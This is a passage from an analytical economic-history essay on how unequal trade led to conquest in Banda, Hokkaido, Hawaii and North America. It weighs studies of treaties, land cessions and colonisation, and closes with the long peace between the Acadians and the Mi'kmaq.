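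Most of those who died had fled to the mountains, where hunger and hardship killed them, according to the Atlas of Mutual Heritage, a Dutch database of colonial sites. The Dutch deported about 800 people to Batavia, their headquarters on Java. They tortured and executed 44 *orang kaya* whom they suspected of plotting to kill Coen. An unknown number of islanders escaped by boat. The usual estimate is that about 14,000 of the 15,000 islanders died, became slaves or fled, but nobody had taken a census.

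Coen's men then divided the nutmeg gardens into plots and gave them to settlers, who had to sell their whole crop to the Company. Slaves did most of the work. This arrangement lasted until 1873.

So the Company replaced an entire population of trading partners while its demand for their product was as strong as ever. It could do this because the islanders' leverage came from owning the trees, which other people could learn to tend. The English company in Bengal could not replace its weavers this way because it could not seize their skill. The Dutch stayed for more than two centuries and had a long-term stake in the islands, like Olson's settled ruler, but that stake was in the groves and did not protect the people who had planted them.

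### The Ainu and the Matsumae

Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands, was home to the Ainu, who lived by hunting, fishing and trade. The Japanese called the island Ezo and held only its southern tip, under a warrior family, the Matsumae. In 1604 the Tokugawa shogunate, Japan's military government, granted the Matsumae the right to trade with the Ainu, according to the Hokkaido Museum. The Ainu supplied salmon, deerskins, furs and eagle feathers, and received rice, sake, cloth and iron tools.

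Japanese lords usually paid their retainers in rice land, but the Matsumae's territory was too cold for rice. From the 1630s they paid with trade instead, giving each retainer the sole right to deal with the Ainu on one stretch of coast. Ainu who had once sailed to Japanese ports to sell now had to take what the retainer's ship offered. According to reports that the neighbouring Tsugaru domain gathered, a hundred dried salmon still bought one bale of rice in the 1660s, but the bale had shrunk from about 30 kilograms to about 11.

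In 1669 an Ainu leader, Shakushain, led a war against the Matsumae family. It grew out of a feud between Ainu groups over hunting and fishing grounds, and not every group joined him. The trigger was certainly the Japanese determination to get the best of every deal, according to the history blog Mike Dash History (2013), but the outnumbered Japanese on the island had also made threats that amounted to promising genocide. Historians therefore disagree about whether this was an economic conflict, a racial one or a war of independence. Matsumae men killed Shakushain at what he believed were peace talks, and the family tightened its control of the trade.

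The commitment problem fits this war fairly well, since the side whose position was getting worse attacked. But the Ainu were already getting less than half as much rice for their fish as before, so they were not guessing about what a stronger neighbour might do later.

In *The Conquest of Ainu Lands* (2001), the historian Brett Walker argues that trade itself prepared the conquest of Ezo, which he treats as a borderland or middle ground, an approach taken from historians of the American West. Ainu hunters killed deer and caught salmon for export as well as for food. Japanese goods became marks of rank, so chiefs needed a steady supply of them. As game and fish became scarcer, people who had bought rice as a luxury began to rely on it. The evidence of depletion is thinner than for the beaver around Fort Albany. Competition between buyers raised prices there, but the Ainu had one buyer, who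 paid badly, so they ran down their stocks without the years of good income.

In the eighteenth century the Matsumae began licensing merchants to run fisheries in Ainu territory. Much of the catch was herring, which farmers further south used as fertiliser. The merchants pressured Ainu to work for them, according to the wiki Samurai Archives. A fishery labourer who ate the merchant's rice had much less to fall back on than a hunter with furs to sell. In 1789 Ainu workers in the east of the island and on nearby Kunashir killed 71 Japanese. The Matsumae executed 37 of the workers.

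Even so, Japan had not annexed the island. The Matsumae directly controlled only a small part of it, and Japanese settlement was sparse. The merchants were getting fish and labour without the expense of governing, and could have continued.

The situation changed as Russian fur traders moved down the Kuril Islands towards Ezo. In 1792 a Russian envoy landed in the east of the island to ask for trade. The shogunate feared that the Ainu might side with the Russians, so it took eastern Ezo from the Matsumae in 1799. It took the rest in 1807, after Russian raids. In 1821, when the danger seemed to have passed, it returned the island to the Matsumae. It took most of it again in 1855, the year Russia and Japan agreed on a border in the Kurils.

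This back and forth is good evidence that fear of Russia drove direct rule. The government took direct control when Russia seemed threatening and gave it up when it did not, though the fisheries needed Ainu workers throughout. Having a rival power nearby had protected Native nations around the Great Lakes for a time, but it had nearly the opposite effect in Ezo. This was probably because the Ainu had no Russian post to trade with and no army that either empire needed, so Japan treated them as a weak point in its defences rather than as allies to win over.

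The Ainu's legal position did not help them. Samurai Archives also reports that the shogunate recognised Korea and the Ryukyu Kingdom as countries but spoke of the Ainu as people under Japanese protection. When the Meiji government renamed the island Hokkaido in 1869 and made it part of Japan, it signed no treaty with the Ainu and paid them nothing. Officials in the capital, not the merchants or the Matsumae, made that decision.

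The government then brought in settlers, took ownership of the land and restricted the Ainu's deer hunting and salmon fishing. The Ainu population had already fallen from about 26,000 in 1807 to about 18,000 in 1854, according to Japanese counts that missed some people. Smallpox probably caused more of this decline than the fisheries did, though the fisheries spread the disease and kept families apart. After annexation the number of Ainu hardly changed, but their share of Hokkaido's population fell from roughly 15 per cent in 1873 to 2 per cent in 1898.

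### Hawaii's sugar treaty

Hawaii was a constitutional kingdom that the major powers recognised. Its people had sold sandalwood to China and supplied whaling ships before foreigners, mostly Americans, built up a sugar industry. An 1850 law let foreigners own land outright. According to the economic historian Sumner La Croix, foreigners and large estates owned most of the land that the government did not own by the end of the century. Native Hawaiians had therefore lost much of their land while they still had their own monarch.

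American import duties kept Hawaii's sugar industry small until 1876, when an 1875 treaty took effect and let Hawaiian sugar into the United States duty-free. In return, Hawaii admitted most American manufactures duty-free. Sugar exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 224.5 million in 1890.

Econlib's *Hawaii*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century history of the tariff, explains why letting in Hawaiian sugar duty-free did not make sugar cheaper for American shoppers. Most of the sugar they ate still came from other countries and carried a duty of 2 cents a pound. If that sugar cost 3 cents before duty, it sold for 5, and so did Hawaiian sugar. The Hawaiian planters kept the extra 2 cents. On the exports of 1890, that comes to about $4.5 million, in a year when Hawaii's total exports were worth $13 million.

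The treaty gave Washington new leverage. *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (La Croix and Grandy 1997) argues that the treaty's normal operation steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. Suppose an irrigation system costs 100 to build and earns a planter 15 a year with duty-free access to the American market, but only 5 without it. If the treaty ends before he builds, he loses only an opportunity. Once he has built, he cannot get the 100 back, and would give up almost 10 a year to keep the treaty. With plantations across the islands in this position, the United States could ask for a great deal.

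The trade treaty between Hawaii and the United States came up for renewal in 1883, and the United States asked for Pearl Harbor in return for renewing it. King Kalākaua opposed the demand. In July 1887 his opponents, backed by an armed militia of white residents, forced him to accept a new cabinet and a constitution that took away most of his power. By October he had accepted the demand and signed the renewal.

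In 1890 Congress passed the McKinley Tariff, which let in raw sugar from every country free of duty and paid American growers two cents a pound to compensate. Hawaiian planters got no payment. By one account, the price of sugar in the islands fell from $100 to $60 a ton in a single day, a drop equal to the payment American growers received. The value of Hawaii's exports dropped to $8 million by 1892.

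Queen Liliʻuokalani succeeded her brother in 1891. In January 1893 she proposed a constitution that would restore the monarchy's powers. A group of American and European residents, the Committee of Safety, moved to depose her, and the American minister in Honolulu, John L. Stevens, had a warship land troops. In a letter quoted by EBSCO, a reference publisher, the queen wrote that she yielded "to the superior force of the United States". The new government immediately asked the United States to annex Hawaii.

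### Did the tariff cause the overthrow?

Tariffs "played a central role" in the overthrow, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025). In the usual account, planters who had lost their place in the American market removed the queen to win it back. Considerable evidence supports this account. *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890—1894* (Castle, 1999) reports that many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation came to support it after 1890, because American growers were receiving the payment and Hawaiian growers were not. A special commissioner whom President Grover Cleveland sent to investigate found that sugar planters backed annexation and most of the population opposed it, according to the introduction to Cleveland's *Message Regarding Hawaiian Annexation*.

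But in 1887, three years before the tariff and while sugar was booming, white residents had already used the threat of force to take most of the king's power. The slump therefore did not create their desire to control the government. One reason they wanted control was labour. A statement in the commissioner's papers, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, accuses the planters of seeking political control so that they could import cheap workers and hold them under laws "equivalent to slavery".

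Labour also gave planters a reason to oppose annexation, since American law would end the contracts that bound their workers for years at fixed wages. Claus Spreckels, the richest sugar magnate in the islands, at first seemed to favour the annexationists. Adler's *Claus Spreckels and the Hawaiian Revolution of 1893* reports that he changed sides when he realised he would lose these contracts, and that he went on fighting annexation after the queen had fallen. Some British planters were royalists too, as was John Cummins, a planter of Hawaiian and English descent who had served in the royal cabinet. All of these men had lost the same two cents a pound on their sugar as other planters.

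It is also unclear how badly the planters were hurt. Castle says that by the summer of 1892 sugar was selling for less than it cost to produce. But output stayed near 300 million pounds a year from 1890 to 1894, according to Econlib, whose chapter treats the hard times mainly as the end of extravagant profits. (Its figure is higher than La Croix's for exports in 1890, so neither should be taken as exact.) Planters with cane in the ground might have kept harvesting at a loss for a season or two, but four years of steady output suggests that most could cover their running costs.

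According to *Tentative Empire* (Castle, 1995), the revolutionaries' delegates in Washington, Lorrin Thurston and W. R. Castle, told American diplomats that the queen's attack on the 1887 constitution had caused the revolution, and that the sugar interests were too divided to have caused it. They needed Washington to believe this because it made the coup look defensive. But the timing does fit their account, since the tariff had been in force for more than two years and the coup came within days of her proposal.

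Scholars disagree about whether Washington used the tariff to bring the kingdom down. La Croix and Grandy call the 1890 act opportunistic. Castle, who studied the politics of the bill, finds that Hawaii hardly figured in it and that McKinley had promised free sugar to western voters. He is persuasive about Congress, but Secretary of State James Blaine did try to profit from the damage. In 1891 Blaine offered to extend the payment to Hawaiian sugar in return for a permanent naval station and the right to land troops, but the queen refused.

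The strongest evidence against sugar as the explanation for annexation is that annexation failed when the planters needed it most. Cleveland, who thought the American part in the coup disgraceful, withdrew the treaty in 1893 but would not restore the queen by force. In 1894 Congress put the duty back on foreign sugar, which restored the planters' advantage while Hawaii remained independent, and the new Republic of Hawaii prospered. The United States annexed it anyway in July 1898, during the war with Spain. *Remembering Annexation* records that one speaker in Congress called the islands "the key to the Pacific". The planters still had reason to want a permanent guarantee, because one act of Congress had already wiped out their advantage. But they had wanted it just as much in 1897, when the Senate did not ratify a new annexation treaty.

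So the tariff probably led more people, mostly planters and merchants, to support annexation. The quarrel over the constitution determined when the coup happened, American troops made the coup hard to resist, and the war with Spain led Congress to approve annexation.

Native Hawaiians had no say in any of this. Estimates of their population in 1778 range from 110,000 to a million. By 1890 it had fallen to 40,622, mostly because of disease. Planters had also brought in workers from China, Japan and Portugal, so the Native Hawaiian share of the islands' population fell from 91 per cent in 1872 to 45 per cent in 1890. At annexation the United States acquired about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land without paying Native Hawaiians, though they were not driven out. The contract workers benefited, because American law freed them from their contracts in 1900.

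### Three triggers

Of the three conquests, only Banda's came from a buyer's wish to control supply. If the Dutch company had been content to buy nutmeg alongside the English, it would have had little reason to empty the islands of their people. As the only growers of nutmeg, the Bandanese had bargaining power while buyers competed, but this also made them a target for a buyer determined to end the competition.

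In Hokkaido, trade left the Ainu unable to resist annexation but did not cause it. The Matsumae and their merchants had been getting what they wanted for generations at very little expense. The Japanese government decided to govern the island only when an outside threat made it worth governing, and it cared more about the coastline than about the herring trade.

In Hawaii, the people who seized power already lived there and, unlike the East India Company's men in Bengal, meant to stay. The planters' fortunes depended on the US Congress, in which they had no vote, and joining the United States was a way to make their access to the American market permanent. The American government was much less eager for annexation than they were, and turned them down for five years.

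In all three places newcomers came to outnumber the original inhabitants, but at different stages. Coen replaced the Bandanese during the conquest. Japanese settlers came to Hokkaido in large numbers only after the government had taken it. In Hawaii the planters had replaced most of their Native workers while the kingdom was still independent, so by 1893 a strike by Native Hawaiians could no longer have stopped the sugar harvest.

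## Statistical studies of treaties, battles, land cessions and colonisation

Anderson and McChesney tested their raid-or-trade model by counting treaties and battles between the United States and Native nations. Reason reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade between 1790 and 1840, that battles outnumbered treaties for the next thirty years, and that after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaty making stopped. Truth on the Market dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830.

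Native nations had ceded much of the land before the fighting increased. Carlos and colleagues studied 1,855 present-day counties where the first cession took place between 1790 and 1871. It had taken place by the 1820s in half of these counties and by the 1840s in 74 per cent. Western counties are larger, so the share by area was lower, but the United States still got much of the eastern half of the country in decades with few recorded battles.

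### What counts as a treaty or a battle

The number of battles depends heavily on the source. The US Army's official list, *Named Campaigns*, lists fourteen campaigns against Native nations from 1790 to 1891, nine of them after the Civil War. A historical atlas from 1932 lists 160 major battles between the Revolution and 1890. Using military records, Robert Anderson found more than 1,800 violent incidents between the army and Native nations from 1830 to 1897.

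All three leave out most killings by civilians. Officials encouraged some of these killings, and Carlos and colleagues mention bounties for scalps in California in 1859, Minnesota in 1863 and Arizona in 1864. This gap complicates tests of whether the army made the frontier more violent. Because soldiers filed reports and settlers mostly didn't, the number of recorded battles could rise when the army took over the fighting, even if no more people died.

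Treaties are also hard to count. In 1835 a group of Cherokee willing to move west signed the Treaty of New Echota. The Cherokee Nation called the treaty invalid, and Carlos and colleagues agree that it was, under both Cherokee and American law. A simple count would record one treaty and no battle, even though the army later marched the Cherokee still in Georgia to what is now Oklahoma.

In California, more than 100 nations signed eighteen treaties in 1851 and early 1852. They agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties because the reserved land included some of the state's best mining country. One California senator said the whole army could not have kept miners out. The nations lost their land without compensation, and the treaties stayed sealed until 1905.

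The Senate amended the 1851 treaty of Fort Laramie with nations of the northern Plains, so the nations had to agree to it again. Not all of them had done so, according to a note in a volume of federal statutes printed in 1859, which the University of Nebraska–Lincoln reproduces. Congress was nevertheless paying money under the treaty.

These problems make "treaty" a poor measure of peaceful exchange, but the pattern in Anderson and McChesney's counts is too large for definitions alone to explain. Treaties also ended partly because Congress stopped recognising Native nations in 1871 as powers with which the United States could make treaties. The government went on acquiring land by agreement, statute and presidential order, none of which would appear in a count of treaties.

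### Did a standing army make the difference?

Anderson and McChesney attribute the change to the standing army, which moved the cost of war from settlers to taxpayers. Their explanation works only if taxpayers accept this cost. Suppose a war costs 1,000 and wins land worth 400, which 100 settlers will share. If 10,000 taxpayers, including the settlers, split the cost equally, each pays 0.1 and each settler makes a net gain of 3.9. The country loses 600, but no single taxpayer loses enough to make it worth organising against the war.

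Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, formalise this argument in a model where violence becomes more likely as the group that pays grows larger than the group that benefits. As evidence that soldiers themselves wanted wars, The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* quotes General Sherman's complaint in 1866 that he did not see how "we can make a decent excuse for an Indian war". The remark is suggestive, but it comes from one general and doesn't show that officers started wars to advance their careers.

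Testing the explanation requires knowing when the standing army began, and accounts disagree. Reason dates it to the Mexican War in the 1840s, which fits the counts fairly well. The American Conservative and the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* date it to the end of the Civil War, about twenty years after battles began to outnumber treaties. Windisch (2018) argues that Americans had already accepted the need for a standing army in the 1790s, after a Native alliance destroyed an American force in the Ohio country. If he is right, the army existed throughout the decades when treaties were most common.

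Taxpayers were also paying for frontier wars long before the 1840s. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote to David Campbell, a judge in what is now Tennessee, about settlers encroaching on Native land. He warned that a war to "gratify a few intruders" would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes", meaning the value of the intruders' settlements. His figure was not a careful estimate, but he described the same division of costs and benefits that Anderson and McChesney would use two centuries later. He drew the opposite conclusion, that it would be fairer and cheaper to send troops against the intruders.

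The US government kept paying for wars with Native nations. AccessGenealogy lists the soldiers it employed in these wars before 1846, including 5,031 in the Black Hawk War of 1832 and 41,122 in the Florida war against the Seminoles. The Florida figure exceeds the standing army of 25,000 that remained after the Civil War, although it presumably includes many who served only briefly. The list does not separate regular soldiers from militia, but this matters less if the federal government also paid the militia, because settlers would not have borne the full cost of either.

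In 1792 settlers had some reason to want a war at other people's expense, but the government had good reasons to refuse them, since Native nations could still defeat its army and the squatters had few votes. In 1807 Congress authorised the government to remove squatters with troops, though it rarely did. Squatters gained political influence as their numbers grew. From 1830 Congress passed a series of temporary laws that gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied, and it made this right permanent in 1841. By then settlers had much more influence over what the army did.

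Evidence from Canada suggests the same. Britain paid for the troops in colonial Canada and largely managed policy towards Native nations from London. According to Candela and Geloso, conflicts there before 1867 were fewer and less intense than in the United States, and violence increased after Canada became a country. Although settlers in Canada did not pay the full cost of war, they could not order one. Candela and Geloso offer this explanation only as a possibility for future research. Canada also had fewer settlers and less land that farmers wanted, which could also explain the difference.

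The main case in their study is Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy, where French settlers and the Mi'kmaq lived in peace for more than a century, until British forces deported most of the settlers in 1755. The settlers could not count on an army, so they would have suffered the losses of a war themselves. In Quebec, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend a colony of 3,215 people, and the regiment campaigned against the Mohawks. This difference fits the theory, but Acadia and Quebec also differed in other ways. For example, Quebec had become involved in wars between Native nations, and the Acadians farmed drained salt marsh, which the Mi'kmaq had less need to defend.

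In *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022) divided the American West into six military departments and recorded whether each department had a deadly conflict between the army and a Native nation in each month from 1869 to 1890. The department of California had one in 98 of the 264 months.

Immigration might cause conflict, but conflict might also keep immigrants away. To isolate the effect of immigration, Del Angel and colleagues used the dates of recessions in Britain, which pushed people to emigrate for reasons unconnected with the American West. They estimate that this immigration, combined with access to railways, raised the probability of conflict by about 46 per cent. Neither the size of the army nor discoveries of gold and silver had a significant effect.

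Their result for the army is evidence against the idea that more soldiers meant more wars. The army shrank in the decade after 1867, while the Plains wars continued. But the army was already permanent by 1869, so the study can't show what happened when professional soldiers replaced militia.

The immigration result has problems too. The period contains only two British recessions. British investors helped to finance American railways, so a recession in Britain could have affected the West through railway investment as well as immigration. The immigration figures are national, so they do not show how many people went to each department. Railways carried soldiers and supplies as well as settlers, which made wars cheaper to fight.

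The evidence supports Anderson and McChesney's point about who pays for fighting more strongly than their point about the standing army. Taxpayers were already bearing much of the cost when treaties were common. In the following decades, settlers became far more numerous and politically powerful, and the frontier reached the Plains, where The American Conservative argues that land claims were less clear and therefore harder to negotiate over. The army was one of several things that changed at about the same time, and counts by decade cannot separate their effects.

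### The language of the treaties

Treaty counts also leave out the treaties' terms, which the political scientist Arthur Spirling set out to measure in *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012). He collected 595 documents from 1784 to 1911, including rejected treaties and the agreements, statutes and presidential orders that replaced treaties after 1871.

Spirling used a computer to compare the wording of the documents, without interpreting their meaning, and then used principal components analysis to find the single scale that best captured the differences between them. If one treaty mostly promises peace, another mostly lists the land a nation is giving up, and a third does some of each, the program places the first two far apart because they share few words, and the third somewhere between them.

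A person then has to work out what the scale measures. Words such as "friendship" and "peace" were typical of one end, and words such as "relinquish" and "reservation" were typical of the other. Spirling concluded from these words, and from historians' knowledge of well-known treaties, that the scale ran from conciliatory to harsh.

Spirling examined whether the terms changed after 1871, when the president lost the power to negotiate treaties and the House of Representatives gained more influence over agreements with Native nations. If the procedure mattered, the language should have changed soon afterwards, but he found little sign that it did. His summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, dates the important change to fifty years earlier, when an increasingly powerful United States began to demand more from weakening nations.

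This is good evidence that ending treaties in 1871 did not itself make the terms much worse, but weaker evidence that power alone explains the trend. By the 1820s Native nations had lost their British ally, settlers were arriving in large numbers, and the Supreme Court had confirmed that only the federal government could buy Native land. Any of these could have made the terms harsher.

Spirling concludes more broadly that particular institutions make little difference when one side has overwhelming power. Carlos and colleagues give reason to doubt this, arguing that court rulings helped create the imbalance. In 1810 the Supreme Court let Georgia sell a future right to land that Native nations had not yet ceded. In 1831 the Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation", which meant they could not sue Georgia there as a foreign state. A nation with weaker rights in court does worse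 if negotiations fail, so its bargaining power depends partly on the law. The change in 1871 may have mattered little because earlier changes had already caused most of the loss of bargaining power.

Word choice is also an imperfect measure of how harsh a treaty's terms were. Early treaties often ended wars or made alliances, while later ones transferred land, so part of the trend may reflect this change in purpose rather than tougher bargaining. "Reservation" counts as a harsh word, although a clause creating a reservation could let a nation keep some of its land.

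Catalano (2018), in *Digitally Analyzing the Uneven Ground*, found that treaty drafters often copied content and language from earlier treaties, so the 595 documents are not independent pieces of evidence. If officials reused a harsh treaty as a template, its wording could spread to places where the balance of power was quite different.

A treaty's wording also can't show whether anyone kept its promises. The rejected California treaties promised millions of acres that the nations never received, so a score based on the treaties' wording would make the outcome look better than it was.

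### Settlers in the next county

Carlos and colleagues tested whether land was more likely to pass to the United States when more settlers lived nearby. For each of their 1,855 counties, they recorded the settler population at the start of every decade and found the neighbouring county with the most settlers per square mile. They then used a hazard model, which estimates how likely something is to happen in a given period if it has not happened yet. Its equation is

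A(y) = A(y₀)eˣᵝ.

A(y₀) is the basic chance that a county's land will pass to the United States. The term x stands for the county's characteristics, including its area, its own settler density and that of its most crowded neighbour, and β for the effect of each. A characteristic multiplies the chance. If having some settlers next door adds 0.7 to the exponent, for example, the chance roughly doubles, because e to the power 0.7 is about 2. (The 0.7 is an invented figure.)

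They found that even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely. Because the model also accounts for settlers in the county itself, this suggests that a nation could come under pressure before many outsiders had moved onto its land. Settlement was still very thin in 1830, when settler density averaged 3.9 people per square mile in these counties and 6.2 in the most crowded neighbouring county.

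One reason is that many settlers could not afford to buy land legally. Under the land law of 1785, the government sold public land in lots of at least 640 acres at a minimum of $1 an acre. By 1820 a buyer could get 80 acres for $100, but had to pay in cash. A farm worker in Massachusetts then earned about $1 a day, so the smallest legal purchase cost about 100 days' wages. Surveying could also take years. Many people therefore settled without permission, on public land or across the often unclear boundary with Native territory, and hoped to get legal title later.

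Railways added to the demand for land. In 1862 Congress granted land, including some that Native nations had not ceded, along the route of the first transcontinental railway. The same law required the government to extinguish their title "as rapidly as may be". When the line was finished in 1869, part of it in Nevada still crossed unceded land.

Railway companies and settlers sometimes competed for land. An earlier draft by Carlos and colleagues describes a proposed treaty of 1868 under which a railway company would have bought 8 million acres from the Osage at 20 cents an acre. Settlers wanted the land, and their allies in the House of Representatives helped block the treaty. The House also disliked being left out when the Senate and the Indian Office disposed of land. Some of the opposition that ended treaty making in 1871 was therefore about which Americans would get the land.

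The statistical link between settlers and cessions does not prove that settlers caused the cessions. People may have moved to places where they expected the government to acquire land soon. Good soil would attract settlers and also make officials more eager to buy. Disease and the loss of game could also weaken a nation as settlers approached. The economist Douglas Allen argues that after the Civil War the government used free homesteads to direct settlers towards nations it considered a threat, which would make settlement partly a result of the government's plans to take the land.

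Nearby settlement was not always necessary for a cession either. According to the earlier draft, the chance of a cession rose substantially around 1860 even where the surrounding counties had no settlers. The study also covers only the first cession in each county. Some counties were ceded in as many as five separate transfers, and the later ones may have had different causes.

In Michigan, by comparison, officials were encouraging Native communities to move west in 1838. Most refused, and one group answered, "We do not wish to go West". Only 651 of the 7,600 to 8,300 Native people there left. By 1850 about 6,000 Native people lived in Michigan on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with savings from the annual payments for land they had ceded.

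In the same years, the army forced the Cherokee out of Georgia. Carlos and colleagues think Native communities in Michigan resisted more successfully, probably because settlers wanted their land less. The Cherokee had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on part of their territory. Being useful or successful was not enough to protect them. Two cases can't establish the cause, though, and Georgia's government had also spent years trying to remove the Cherokee. Even in Michigan, the communities that stayed had already lost most of their land.

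### Did force lower the price?

A higher chance of cession does not necessarily mean a worse deal. More settlers also make land more valuable, so a nation with secure rights could have charged more for it. In their earlier draft, Carlos and colleagues acknowledged that nearby settlers might have raised the price Native nations received. In the published version, they argue that bargaining power fell, citing Spirling's finding of harsher language. But harsher language does not show that nations were paid less, and their study does not include the prices paid.

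Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, a thesis at Montana State University, looked directly at prices and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Native land. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. For example, if the elasticity of price with respect to military strength were −0.5, a 10 per cent increase in strength would lower the price by about 5 per cent.

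One would expect this if greater strength mainly lowers the price, but the effect is hard to measure because the United States became stronger as it moved west, where much of the land was drier and would have been cheaper in any case. Data on agreed prices can also overstate what the sellers received, since a treaty might promise ten years of annual payments, along with goods and hunting rights, that the government might not fully deliver. In 1851 the Santee Sioux in Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre. According to the Independent Institute, the government did not keep up the payments, and in 1862, when their crops failed, the Santee went to war.

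### West Africa and the wider colonial record

In North America, Native nations lost their land mainly because settlers wanted it. West Africa had few European settlers, which makes it a better place to study whether a change in trade led to conquest. European merchants had bought enslaved people and goods on its coast for centuries. During the nineteenth century, exports of palm oil, groundnuts and other goods replaced the Atlantic slave trade. From the 1880s, European governments took over most of the region.

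Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer (2018) found in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble?* that West African export prices rose sharply between 1835 and 1885, then fell during the colonial period. They used trade records to estimate the region's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. If palm oil doubles in price while cloth stays the same, a barrel of oil buys twice as much cloth. Their findings challenge the view that falling export prices led to colonisation. On that view, trade became less profitable, European merchants and African suppliers quarrelled over who should bear the loss, and some merchants asked their governments to step in.

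So conquest followed a long boom, unlike in the fur trade, where Native suppliers became easier to push aside as demand for beaver fell. Frankema and colleagues argue that the boom gave European powers an economic reason to want control of West Africa. The region made up a larger share of France's imperial trade than of Britain's, which they think helps explain why France took the lead in conquering the interior.

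The rise in prices explains why West Africa was worth having better than it explains why Europeans conquered it in the 1880s. Prices had been rising for fifty years, and merchants had been profiting without governing the interior. A slump in the years just before conquest could still have contributed, since merchants in trouble would have cared more about recent prices than about those of 1835. At about the same time, quinine reduced deaths from malaria, European armies got much better guns, and France, Britain and Germany each feared that a rival would claim territory first. Price data alone cannot show how much each of these mattered.

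In *Who Was Colonized and When?*, Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) compared countries outside Europe to see which ones European powers colonised, and how early. Countries with longer histories of farming and organised states, two of the study's measures of development before colonisation, were generally less likely to become colonies, or became colonies later. Dangerous diseases and distance from Europe also tended to protect a region or delay its conquest.

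These findings are a reasonable guide to how hard a place was to conquer, but most of the characteristics measured changed very slowly. Bengal had a long history of farming and government both in 1700, when the East India Company was buying its cloth, and in 1765, when the Company took over its tax collection. Such comparisons can help explain why Europeans conquered much of the Americas before they conquered India, but not why the Company's relationship with Bengal changed in the eight years to 1765.

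Using modern countries as units also hides much of the detail. The East India Company took control of different parts of India over nearly a century, so any single date for India's colonisation is partly arbitrary. A date of conquest also leaves out what came before it, so two countries can have the same date even if one had traded with its conqueror for 200 years and the other hardly at all.

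## Unequal trade that lasted without conquest

Historians of conquest study Bengal, Ohio, Banda, Hokkaido and Hawaii because all of them came under a stronger power's rule. These cases can show how trade turned into conquest, but not how often it did, because they leave out every trading relationship that ended some other way.

Leaving out the relationships that lasted can also mislead us about what causes conquest. Suppose there were 100 unequal trading relationships and 20 ended in conquest. In 18 of those 20, a rival buyer had left shortly before, which looks like strong evidence that a rival's departure makes conquest more likely. But suppose rivals also left in 72 of the 80 relationships that lasted. Then the stronger side conquered 18 of the 90 peoples who lost a rival buyer and 2 of the 10 who did not. Both rates are one in five, so the departures made no difference.

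A real count of how often trade ended in conquest would also depend on its date. Europeans traded on the West African coast for about four centuries before they annexed most of it, so a count made in 1850 would include this as trade that had lasted, but by 1900 it would count as a conquest. Counting conquests per year of trade is fairer, since one conquest in four hundred years is a much lower rate than one in ten. But a general rate would require a list of trading relationships compiled without regard to how they ended.

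Picking cases because trade lasted creates the opposite bias. Those cases can still show that conquest was avoidable, and suggest what prevented it.

### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

French settlers reached Acadia, on the Bay of Fundy, in 1605. They sold farm produce, cloth and tools to the Mi'kmaq and bought meat and furs from them. They resold many of the furs to New England, which was illegal while France ruled the region.

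Both sides gained from trade, but this can't be the whole reason for their long peace. Candela and Geloso point out that Quebec, New York, New England and the country around Hudson Bay had a combined fur trade more than twenty times the size of Acadia's, on the available figures. Violence between settlers and Native peoples was still frequent in those places.

One difference was where the Acadians farmed. They built earth walls about five feet high, and twice as wide at the base, to keep the sea off the coastal marshes. Valve gates in the walls let fresh water out but no salt water in. The drained marsh made excellent farmland, and the settlers took little that the Mi'kmaq used. They recognised the wooded uplands and valleys, where the Mi'kmaq preferred to hunt, fish and forage, as Mi'kmaq land.

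Candela and Geloso think the dykes made the settlers' promises easier to believe, because settlers who expected a war would not have put years of work into walls that an enemy could breach. Each parish also maintained its dykes through an assembly, which could put pressure on a settler who caused trouble.

The second difference was that the settlers had no army to call on, so they would have had to fight any war themselves. Their assemblies usually came close to unanimity before acting, and Mi'kmaq chiefs had to agree unanimously before going to war. A few men who wanted land or revenge would therefore have found it hard to start a war for everyone else to fight. The delegates chosen by the settlers' assemblies both settled disputes among settlers and negotiated with the Mi'kmaq, so they could tell a neighbour that he was putting everyone at risk. Intermarriage and a shared jargon also helped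 keep the peace.

The Acadians were probably not too poor to be worth raiding. Using French censuses, Candela and Geloso estimate that income per person in Acadia in 1701 was 66 to 106 per cent higher than in Quebec. Acadians also had 1.59 cattle each, compared with 0.86 in Quebec five years later. The income estimates rest on many assumptions, but the cattle figures alone are enough to make poverty unlikely. Much less is known about how well the Mi'kmaq lived. Candela and Geloso infer that the Mi'kmaq gained from the trade partly because hunters around Hudson Bay had done so, which is weak evidence.

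The peace ended because outsiders wanted the Acadians' farms. Britain had acquired the region in 1713, and settlers in New England soon began asking it to remove the Acadians, pointing out that they had sworn only to stay neutral and treating their friendship with the Mi'kmaq as a threat. In 1755, at the start of another war with France, British forces under the governor of Massachusetts began deporting the Acadians. They shipped away about 7,000 people, and another 3,500 fled. *British Public Debt, the Acadian Expulsion and the American Revolution* (Geloso 2018) says that the government in London did not want the deportation but paid for it anyway. The governor's salary depended on an assembly that colonists elected, so the colonists had more influence over him than taxpayers in Britain did.

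The new owners got less than they had hoped. Much of the land had reverted to forest and marsh before British settlers arrived, and the people who knew how to drain it had gone. By 1775, wages in the area had probably fallen to Quebec's level or slightly below.

The Mi'kmaq now faced settlers backed by a government. Officials regulated what the Mi'kmaq could charge and where they could sell, and colonists took village sites for shipyards, mills and farms, which led to serious clashes in the 1760s. Patterson (1993), in *Indian-White Relations in Nova Scotia, 1749-61*, warns against treating Native people in these years as passive victims. But the newcomers eventually outnumbered the Mi'kmaq by more than twenty to one, and the British moved the Mi'kmaq onto reserves, which they later reduced at the request of local settlers.

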